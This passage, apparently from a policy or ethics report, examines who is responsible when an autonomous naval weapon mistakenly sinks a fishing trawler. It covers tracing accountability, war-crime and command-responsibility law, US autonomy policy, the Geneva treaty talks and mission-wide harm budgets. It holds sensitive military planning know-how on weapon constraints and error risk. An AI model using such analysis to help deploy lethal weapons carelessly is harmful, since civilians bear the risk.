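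They also hold that nobody may take this gamble with a weapon meant to kill or permanently injure people, because that would be gambling with other people's lives. They would therefore have forbidden the mission if the commander intended to kill the minelayers' crews, and nobody's signature could have made it acceptable. They would permit a vehicle meant to disable a ship's propeller, as long as the navy had reduced the risk of deaths as far as possible. If that vehicle accidentally sank a trawler, the people who had accepted the risk would be responsible.

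Classifying weapons by purpose has an odd result, since the fishermen would die in either case. An artillery officer also gambles with other people's lives, so Taddeo and Blanchard have to show that an autonomous weapon's errors are different in kind. They say that testers cannot examine every situation in which such a weapon might behave unexpectedly. That is a strong reason to keep a new weapon away from civilians, but a weaker reason to forbid one whose error rate in certain waters is well known and lower than a human crew's.

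Both proposals depend on free consent, and Chomanski examines whether Taddeo and Blanchard's would work in real institutions. Free consent is difficult in the military because an officer who refuses to sign may lose a promotion, and a navy that has spent billions on a fleet of vehicles will want someone to sign. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that officers formally record whether they are willing. Arkin's responsibility advisor, which has the operator type his name before a mission, could keep such a record, but his name would not show how much pressure he was under.

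### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a different account of control. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Their tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. Himmelreich points out that tracking demands a lot of the machine, whereas his own definition demands a lot of the commander.

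The commander had a moral reason not to attack fishermen, and the vehicle attacked them. A single mistake does not show that the system failed the tracking condition, since people who respond to reasons also make mistakes. It matters whether the classifier usually lets trawlers pass, and an average error rate can hide the answer. Suppose 2% of the harmless vessels in the tests were old wooden trawlers, and the classifier labelled 5% of these as hostile and none of the others. The overall error rate would be:

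0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

The commander's report gives this figure. But if all 15 harmless vessels near the enemy base are old wooden trawlers, the chance of at least one error is about 54%, not 1.5%. A classifier like this does not respond to the fact that matters most in those waters. The commander fully understood his order but did not know how dangerous it was.

The next step in tracing is to find who knew, or should have known, about the trawlers. This may show that someone was at fault for a death that at first seemed to be nobody's fault. If a tester saw the pattern and left it out of the report, much of the blame belongs to the tester. If the report included it and the commander did not read that far, the commander is to blame. If nobody checked the results for different kinds of vessel, someone probably should have, because fishing boats are common near coasts.

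Sometimes nobody will be at fault. Suppose the error rate is one in 1,000 for every kind of vessel, and the testers and the commander all know it. Tracing then leads back to people who understood the risk and had good reason to accept it. Philosophers often explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control his car but is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Unlike the driver's choice to drink, the commander's earlier choice was not wrong, so tracing can show who must explain the deaths without showing that anyone deserves blame for them.

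### When the nearest person takes the blame

After an accident, people may blame whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person could not have prevented it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, an operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the reputation of the system and its builders.

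In the trawler case, the person blamed could be the commander or the junior officer who released the vehicle from the submarine. The Naval Postgraduate School group wants a single, legally culpable person, which makes misplaced blame more likely, because an inquiry that has already found someone to blame has less reason to look for the tester who left out the trawlers. The group recognises that a manufacturer or programmer may be responsible for a faulty design. But according to Champagne and Tonkens, the US military certifies equipment as fit for service, which leaves the operator solely responsible. If they are right, certification by other people would make the trawler commander responsible for a classifier that he could not examine.

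Keeping a person in contact with the vehicle might make the problem worse. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer marks each aircraft as friend or foe, and who has to act on these marks within moments. Suppose the underwater vehicle had a working link to an operator, who saw only the words "minelayer, 99% certain" before approving the attack. He would have made the final decision without any way to discover the mistake. An inquiry would find it easier to blame the operator than the absent commander, although the operator had understood less about the risk.

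Separate signatures would offer some protection. The testers could sign the error rates for each kind of vessel, and the commander could sign his choice of waters and the risk he accepted there. Each would then answer for a decision he had made. The signatures would also help investigators. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that it becomes harder to establish who was responsible as systems become more complex.

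### Whether some gaps are tolerable

Matthias describes an accident for which nobody is responsible. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody can justly be responsible, but he objects to weapons that *typically* cause such deaths.

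The philosopher Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. An abstract filed in Oxford University's research archive under the title *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that this position makes no sense, because calling something a gap already implies that it should concern us, just as calling something a calamity implies that it bothers someone. But this objection is largely about wording. If Königs said "absence" instead of "gap", the question would still be whether the absence does any harm.

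If the commander and the testers all acted reasonably, it is tolerable that nobody is to blame for what the vehicle did, and punishing one of them would add an injustice. This may still be hard to accept. Himmelreich mentions what the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but can find nobody who deserves it. That desire is one reason the nearest operator is at risk of being punished unfairly.

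Having nobody who must explain the deaths, compensate the families and correct the fault is much harder to tolerate, and a navy can prevent this by assigning those duties before launch. Someone can hold these duties without having done wrong. The duties also affect who is to blame later. Suppose the inquiry finds that the classifier confuses wooden trawlers with minelayers, and the navy sends the vehicle back to the same waters without correcting it. If it sinks a second trawler, the people who knew of the fault and approved the mission cannot claim that the deaths were a blameless accident.

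## What law and military policy require of commanders

Whatever moral view people take of the commander whose vehicle sank the trawler, he and his government may have to answer to a court or an inquiry. This can happen through four legal routes, each with its own test.

| Route | Who answers | What someone has to show | The trawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander's own crime | The commander | He meant to make an unlawful attack or, under some rules, knowingly risked one | Almost certainly no crime, since he was trying to sink minelayers |
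| Command responsibility | The commander | People under him committed a crime that he failed to prevent or punish | No subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility | His government | Its forces broke international law | Possible, though lawyers disagree about reasonable mistakes |
| Discipline and civil liability | Anyone with a duty under national law | Usually negligence or a neglected duty | Possible if somebody skipped a check |

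The two treaties that matter most here are Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court. Britain has joined both, while the United States has joined neither but accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law.

### Whether sinking the hospital ship is a war crime

Under one of Brutzman and McGhee's two orders for the decoy mission, the swarm sinks a hospital ship, and they call the sinking a war crime. The Second Geneva Convention forbids attacks on military hospital ships once their government has notified the other side of them. But breaking that rule is a war crime only if someone broke it with a guilty state of mind.

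The Rome Statute makes it a crime to "intentionally" direct an attack at medical transport that lawfully displays the red cross. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. He must also know the relevant facts, such as that the target is a hospital ship. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact clears him if it means he lacked the required intention or knowledge, even if the mistake was unreasonable.

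The people who set the signal threshold and activated the swarm wanted to stop a hostile warship. On these rules they are not guilty, however careless they were. The answer changes with what the commander knew:

| What the commander knew | Rome Statute | "Wilful" attack, as the Yugoslavia tribunal read it |
|---|---|---|
| The contact was a hospital ship, and he sent the swarm to attack it | Guilty | Guilty |
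| The swarm was virtually certain to attack a hospital ship | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| There was a serious risk of this, and he accepted it | Probably not guilty | May be guilty |
| Nothing, though he should have found out | Not guilty | Not guilty |

International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough to convict a commander. Judges at the International Criminal Court have described the awareness that Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires as virtual certainty. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. It held that the word "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I includes recklessness but not negligence.

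The difference could decide the trawler case. If the commander had known about the classifier's weakness with old wooden trawlers and sent the vehicle among them anyway, he would have accepted a 54% chance that it would attack at least one. Most people would call that reckless, but it is far below virtual certainty.

The hospital ship belongs to the defenders, which complicates the case further. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as violence "against the adversary", and international judges have disagreed about how far the law of armed conflict protects members of a force from their own side. If the incident happened in peacetime, there would be no armed conflict and so no war crime. A court martial for negligence would be far more likely.

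The label fits the adversary better, because its agents knew what the ship was and planted the transmitters so that somebody would attack it. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that tricking a swarm of drones counts as directing an attack.

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows how an inquiry might treat the defenders if the ship had not been their own. A gunship crew mistook the hospital for a building that the Taliban had seized, and the attack killed 42 people. US military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but they did not call this a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties,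 and none faced criminal charges. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, disputed that the lack of intent ruled out a war crime.

### Why command responsibility does not fit a vehicle

Command responsibility looks more promising, because a commander can be guilty under it without intending a crime. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires all of the following:

- The accused was a military commander, or effectively acted as one, and had effective control over the forces concerned.
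- Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- He knew that they were committing it or about to commit it or, in the circumstances, should have known.
- He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.
- The crime resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

Additional Protocol I has a narrower test of knowledge than the Rome Statute. Under Article 86, a superior is responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it or had information that should have led him to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it. A commander could fail this test if he had a warning in his files but never read it. If he never asked for the information, he would probably pass, though he might still fail the Rome Statute's "should have known" test. Article 87 requires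 governments to make commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches, and ensure that their subordinates know the rules.

These provisions apply well to the people who prepare a vehicle. An officer who deliberately loads an order to torpedo lifeboats is a subordinate committing a crime, and a commander who knows and does nothing can also be guilty. But a vehicle that mistakes a trawler for a minelayer has no intention or knowledge, so it commits no crime, and its commander has only failed to prevent an accident. He cannot punish the vehicle either. Article 86 uses the word "breach", which might not always require a guilty mind, but the breach must still be a person's.

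The law professor Peter Margulies has proposed adapting the doctrine to require "dynamic diligence" of commanders. They would have to keep assessing how an autonomous weapon performs and adjust its limits and human supervision accordingly. Under this standard, a commander would be responsible if he sent a vehicle back to the same waters after it had sunk a trawler. The standard would be less effective against a first mistake on a four-day mission without contact, because the commander could assess and adjust only before launch.

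Any such extension faces two objections. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and forbids them to extend a definition by analogy, so they cannot simply treat a machine as a subordinate. The extension may also be unfair. A commander who ignores his sailors' crimes shares the guilt for deliberate acts, whereas convicting a commander over the trawler would brand him a war criminal for carelessness alone. A separate offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon would describe his conduct more accurately, but governments would have to create it and then prosecute their own officers.

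Distance could make even an adapted doctrine hard to apply. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. One of their reasons was that the trial judges had not properly considered how little a remote commander could do to investigate. A naval commander could make a similar argument about the four days when he could not reach his vehicle, but it would not excuse what he neglected before launch.

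### The government, the court martial and the families

A government is responsible for what its armed forces do with their equipment, even if no human chose the target. Claimants must show that the attack broke international law, but they do not have to prove any officer guilty of a crime. If the commander and testers took all reasonable care and the vehicle still sank the trawler, some lawyers would find no breach.

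The nearest precedent at sea is the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Families had also sued the government and several manufacturers of the ship's Aegis combat system, but an American appeals court rejected their case in 1992, holding that the law does not allow such claims over combat, even against contractors. Relatives of the trawler's crew might face the same obstacle if they sued the maker of a faulty classifier in the United States.

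The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual had committed a crime. This would suit the trawler families better than a prosecution that is likely to fail. But a rich government might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of using such weapons.

Military discipline is the most likely way to hold the commander himself responsible, because it covers negligence. The charges over the loss of HMNZS *Manawanui*, for example, did not involve war crimes. American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect. If the commander had skipped the rehearsal of his order or failed to read the test report, a court martial could convict him without proof that he intended to harm anyone.

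### Taking precautions hours before the attack

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I nevertheless places duties on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly treats the rules on attacks as obligations of people, not of weapons. Someone who launches a vehicle has to meet these duties early:

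| Duty under Article 57 | A submarine captain at the moment of firing | A commander launching a vehicle hours earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Checks this contact | Checks who uses the area, and how often the classifier mislabels those kinds of vessel |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | Chooses the weapon and the angle of attack | Chooses the vehicle, waters, hours and stand-off distances |
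| Not launch an attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm | Weighs the harm from this shot | Weighs the worst attacks that his order would allow |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive | Holds fire | Needs a link, or a constraint that makes the vehicle stop |

The protocol requires less for fighting purely at sea. Its detailed rules on attacks apply when people or objects on land are at risk, and otherwise Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, gives duties close to those in the table to anyone who plans, decides upon or executes an attack. The manual is not a treaty, but many navies consult it.

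Information about ship positions soon goes out of date. A merchant ship at 12 knots can be 72 nautical miles away after six hours, and more than 1,100 after four days. A commander who checks the strait before launch learns almost nothing about which ships will be there on the fourth day. He can still learn what kinds of ship normally use it, when the ferries run and whether the fishing season has started. He needs these facts to choose an area and an expiry time.

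Lawyers also have to decide what counts as "an attack". If the whole patrol is one attack, the commander decides on it at launch, and his precautions must cover every target the vehicle might choose. If each torpedo is a separate attack, it is unclear who decides on the second and third, because nobody is in contact with the vehicle. The first reading is safer for civilians because it leaves a person responsible for the precautions. But it works only for a limited patrol, since nobody can realistically verify a week of unknown targets across an ocean.

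The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet without a communications link to the vehicle. It is better read as requiring more certainty before launch when the commander can intervene less afterwards. Read literally, the duty arises only when something "becomes apparent", so it would never arise for a commander who is out of contact, and he could perversely avoid it by making sure he heard nothing. Long-range missiles raise the same problem, although a person has usually chosen the target before launch.

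Constraints in the order can partly replace a captain's judgment. A rule against firing when another vessel is near the target stops the attack much as a captain would. But the vehicle will not stop for anything the constraints do not cover, such as survivors in the water or a crew trying to surrender.

Many governments take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A submarine commander can fairly argue that he could not call his vehicle without revealing his position. This excuses him from calling, but he still had to consider beforehand whether he could use a shorter mission, a smaller area or a surface craft with a radio. If one of these would have done the job at acceptable risk, he failed to take a feasible precaution.

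The law on naval mines is less absolute than the Naval Postgraduate School group's claim that nobody may release uncontrolled robots with lethal potential at sea. Under a Hague convention of 1907, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour of its layer losing control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. The convention also allows anchored mines that nobody controls, as long as those who lay them take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. The law has therefore accepted some weapons without continuous control for more than a century, while limiting how long or where they stay dangerous. An armed vehicle is not a contact mine, but a commander could sensibly apply the same idea by setting the vehicle's permission to fire to expire.

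### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy

American commanders must also follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates them must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules.

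The directive does not define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is partly deliberate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgement does not always require manual control. A commander could therefore comply by exercising his judgement before launch. But after the trawler sinks, neither he nor his critics could easily show whether he had exercised enough.

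For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must approve the project before formal development and again before forces receive the weapon. They look for evidence from realistic tests that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The 2012 text also told testers to check whether a software change had created new operating states or changed how the weapon moves between states. An officer reads these transitions in the group's mission orders.

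The 2023 revision kept the central phrase and made several changes:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and geographic area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time.
- Weapons that use artificial intelligence must follow the department's ethical principles for AI.
- A new working group advises the officials who review proposals.
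- Some weapons that defend uncrewed craft against other equipment no longer need senior review, provided that an operator supervises them.

The rule on time and area closely resembles the group's constraint outcome. A vehicle that ends its goal at a boundary and follows the next step in its order is doing what the directive requires. But the reviewers examine the weapon, not each order a commander later gives it, so they would not see a mission file in which the request for permission was unreachable, as it was in the group's hospital ship order. The commander would be responsible for finding that mistake.

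The commander also depends on how well other people have done their jobs. A report published on 14 October 2026 by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, gives some reason to doubt that they have done them well. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, if nobody monitors a classifier after delivery, the commander may not learn that it has started to mistake trawlers for minelayers.

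In December 2026 it was uncertain which version of the directive applied. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge of National* (2026) suggests that a classified annex will settle the rules on autonomous weapons, but the memorandum orders the annex and the update separately and does not connect them.

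The memorandum requires agencies to adopt only AI that is "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. If the new directive applied that definition strictly, no commander could send an armed vehicle out of contact for four days. The Pentagon could avoid this by counting the vehicle's own checks as monitoring, but that would greatly weaken the definition. The memorandum also states that commanders remain accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns privacy and civil liberties, not the use of force.

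The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Modern Diplomacy interprets the memorandum as partly a response to the AI developer Anthropic. If a developer learns that commanders are using its model to attack people without proper human judgement, it can complain, but it may not switch the model off. Because the government keeps the power to stop such use, it should also bear most of the responsibility for continuing it.

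Congress may put parts of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the weapon selected its targets, which would help investigators after a mistake. The other requirements suit a drone with a good radio link better than an underwater vehicle. The committee would also have to say whether an order with a constraint outcome counts as a way to stop the weapon. The draft would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

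According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

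A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument, under a mandate that left open whether the result would be binding (UN, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript, but weakened the text to reach that consensus. Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft had lost agreed language on predictability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the two countries later had several safeguards removed, including requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a human verify any military target selected by AI before a strike.

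That second deletion matters a great deal for vehicles out of contact. Under such a rule, a commander might still have sent a vehicle to sink a particular frigate he had identified himself, but he could hardly have let it choose among passing vessels, because nobody could have verified its choice. The trawler mission would probably have been unlawful from the start, even with a much better classifier.

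The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm commitment* (2026) reports that they did not succeed. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

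The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots' as fears over AI* (2026) reports that the US had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The US has long argued that existing law already covers these weapons. It does, but it leaves open two questions that a treaty could answer: what a commander must know before launching a vehicle that will choose its own target, and how long he may leave it unsupervised.

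Support for a treaty is broad, but a majority cannot overcome the consensus rule. Counts of that support measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, listed more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries support binding rules within a fairly short time. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument.

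The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told KCLU that machines cannot read context as humans do and may fail to recognise a soldier who is wounded or wants to surrender. A vehicle that attacks ships has fewer such signals to read, but it may still have to recognise a crew that is abandoning ship. For other autonomous weapons, the organisation's 2021 position would limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require human supervision with a chance to intervene. A commander can write most of the limits into an order as true-or-false constraints, but a vehicle out of contact could not meet the supervision requirement, however carefully the commander wrote the order.

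Governments that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the UN process, as they did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in the Ottawa Convention. KCLU notes that the United States never ratified that convention but over time stopped deploying such mines and reduced its stockpile. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might leave allied fleets under different rules. A British officer could be forbidden to launch a vehicle that the American officer beside him may lawfully use, and a coalition commander would need rules of engagement that both could follow.

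## From control of one vehicle to accountability for a whole mission

In a coalition, dozens of people may work on an attack before anyone releases a weapon, and most of them never see the target. Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher at VU University Amsterdam, talked to more than fifty military practitioners to find out what each of them decides. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that people control an attack at many points.

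### Who decides before anyone fires

NATO's targeting process has six phases, which begin after the member governments agree on the aims of the operation and the broad types of target. The table applies these phases to the mission against enemy minelayers.

| Phase | What people decide | In the minelayer mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | What the operation must achieve, and within what limits | Keep the strait open without harming fishing crews |
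| 2. Target development | Which targets qualify, and which matter most | Check the intelligence on the minelayers and review the law |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon suits each target, and how much civilian harm to expect | Choose the vehicle and estimate the risk to trawlers |
| 4. Commander's decision | Which attacks to approve, and who carries them out | Assign the mission to a submarine |
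| 5. Planning and execution | The route, the timing and the attack itself | Write and rehearse the order, then launch |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack worked and was lawful | Read the vehicle's log and look for other evidence |

Most arguments about human control concern the fifth phase. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told Ekelhof that 85% to 90% of targeting is intelligence work. Ekelhof does not vouch for the figure, but intelligence staff clearly strongly influence which targets a commander considers.

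In her post for the ICRC, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night through cloud and heavy rain. The pilot flies within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it, and the bombs steer themselves by GPS. The pilot never sees the compound, and other people gathered the intelligence and did the legal analysis before take-off. The campaign group Article 36 argues that pressing a button when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not substantive human control. Ekelhof thinks it more useful to ask whether the armed force as a whole controls its critical decisions.

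An operator who watches an armed vehicle over a live link may be in much the same position as the pilot. He can veto a shot if his screen shows a ferry beside the target. But Ekelhof mentions that insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre and leave a week later, and local people then start to return. The building looks the same on the screen, so the operator relies on somebody else to have updated the intelligence. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical strike that kills six noncombatants, and suggests also examining the weapon's designers and the planner who authorised it to strike in that area.

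Ekelhof's account fits the F-16 case better than the minelayer mission. In the F-16 case, people had examined and approved the specific compound. In the minelayer mission, they approved a type of ship and an area, and the classifier determined which vessels were of that type. Nobody approved the trawler as a target, and adding lawyers to the second phase would not have changed that.

Involving many people gives an armed force more chances to catch a mistake, but it also lets each person assume that somebody else has checked. Software can sharply reduce the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting tool called the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team may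 be just as careful, but it has 99% fewer people who might notice that something looks wrong.

The operational commander cannot check every coordinate, but he can make sure that the people who check them have enough time and information and are free to refuse. He also has to consider the combined effect of all the approved attacks, since nobody below him can see it.

### Limits that hold for each vehicle and fail for the mission

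Suppose a commander sends out thirty vehicles. Each may make one strike, with no more than one expected civilian death. "Expected" means an average weighted by probability, so a strike with a 10% chance of killing ten civilians counts as one expected death. Even if every vehicle stays within its limit, the orders together permit thirty expected deaths, a total that perhaps nobody has considered.

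The total does not by itself make the strikes disproportionate, because thirty strikes may achieve thirty times as much as one. But the military advantage of separate strikes often does not add up this way. Suppose the vehicles are sinking supply barges to force a garrison to surrender, and the garrison will have to surrender once it has lost twenty barges. If the commander uses the surrender to justify each of thirty orders, he or she has counted it thirty times. The last ten strikes add ten expected deaths and almost no military advantage.

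A Carnegie Endowment (2026) essay raises a related concern about decision-support systems, software that recommends targets to people. It discusses how people respond to the recommendations, but also how these systems let forces find and attack more *lawful* targets, faster.

Vehicles can also defeat each other's constraints. Suppose four fuel terminals on an island supply both an enemy fleet and the local hospitals. Each of four vehicles has orders to attack a different terminal, but only if the other three are working. At dawn all four terminals are working, so all four vehicles attack and the hospitals lose their fuel. Each vehicle's check is correct when it is made, but the vehicles are out of contact, so none has information about what the others are about to do.

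Small risks accumulate as well. If each mission has a 0.5% chance of a breach that nobody detects, and the missions are independent, the chance of at least one such breach in 200 missions is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance of two or more breaches is about 26%. To keep the chance of any breach below 5%, the commander would need a breach risk of about 0.026% per mission, or one in 3,900. To be 95% confident that a vehicle met this standard, testers would need roughly 11,700 test missions without a breach.

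It is doubtful that vehicles running the same software would breach their limits independently. Suppose instead there is a 0.5% chance that a faulty update makes all 200 vehicles do so. The average is still one breach, but there is now a 99.5% chance of none and a 0.5% chance of 200. A commander who knows only the average cannot tell these situations apart, although they call for different precautions. The best precaution against a faulty update is to send out a few vehicles and examine them before sending the rest.

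### Constraints for the whole mission

A cap on each strike cannot limit the total, so the commander needs a constraint on the sum. If *hᵢ* is the harm expected from vehicle *i*'s strikes, and *H* is the most he will accept for the whole mission, the constraint is:

h₁ + h₂ + … + h₃₀ ≤ H

No vehicle can check by itself whether the total stays within *H*, because each has data only on its own share. But the commander can divide *H* into budgets before launch. If each vehicle stays within its budget, the total cannot exceed *H*, even if the vehicles cannot communicate. With *H* set at 6, each of the thirty vehicles gets a budget of 0.2.

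Under fixed budgets, a vehicle that finds an important target with an expected harm of 0.5 cannot attack it, even if the other 29 vehicles have used none of their budgets. If the commander can communicate with the vehicles, he can hold some of the budget back and grant it on request. He has to treat a grant as used until the vehicle reports otherwise or its permission expires, because the vehicle may have attacked and then lost contact. Even then, he can reclaim only what he knows the vehicle did not use. The same approach would have saved the hospitals' fuel, because the commander would have issued a single permission to attack a terminal, which only one vehicle could hold.

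Budgets depend on estimates of harm, which may be wrong, so the commander also needs a running count of the harm done. Suppose planners put the chance that a strike will kill any civilians at 10%, and five of the first ten strikes do. If the estimate were right and the strikes independent, the chance of a result at least this bad would be about 1 in 600. The commander should stop and find out why, even if some of the budget remains. Arkin's ethical adaptor makes a similar comparison for a single robot. But if thirty robots each cause one unexpected death, each may stay below its own threshold, so somebody has to combine the reports.

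Orders can also conflict. One might let a vehicle attack any submerged contact in an area while another sends a friendly vehicle through it. According to Ekelhof, NATO staff already coordinate targets with other operations, partly to prevent friendly fire. Software could do this for mission orders by comparing their areas, depths, times and permissions. Thirty orders make 435 pairs and 200 make 19,900, too many for officers to compare by hand but easy for a computer. The Naval Postgraduate School group's published rules deal with one order at a time, so the group would have to add this check. It would still need the shared budget, because any two of the thirty strikes may be acceptable together even if all thirty together are not.

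Finally, somebody must be able to halt the whole operation. The plan should name this person and a deputy, and state which results oblige them to stop, such as a given number of strikes that kill civilians. Without a threshold set in advance, an officer who badly wants the operation to succeed can keep finding reasons to wait for more information.

A halt order has no effect on a vehicle that cannot receive it. The commander can give such vehicles permission to attack that expires unless he renews it. If the fleet makes 15 attacks a day, a six-hour permission allows up to about four more attacks after he decides to stop, and a four-day permission allows up to 60. A vehicle only has to receive a signal to get the renewal, which is safer than transmitting one, but a submerged vehicle may have to come close to the surface.

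The commander can also launch vehicles in batches. Suppose a hidden fault gives each mission a 50% chance of breaching a limit. A first batch of ten would then have a 99.9% chance of at least one breach. If the review after that batch finds the fault, it will have caused about five breaches, compared with about 100 if all 200 vehicles had launched together. Launching in batches is slow, however, and an enemy may not allow the time.

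### How many vehicles one person can supervise

A person with the power to halt an operation must also be able to follow it. The most relevant field trial comes from OFFSET, a robot swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can.

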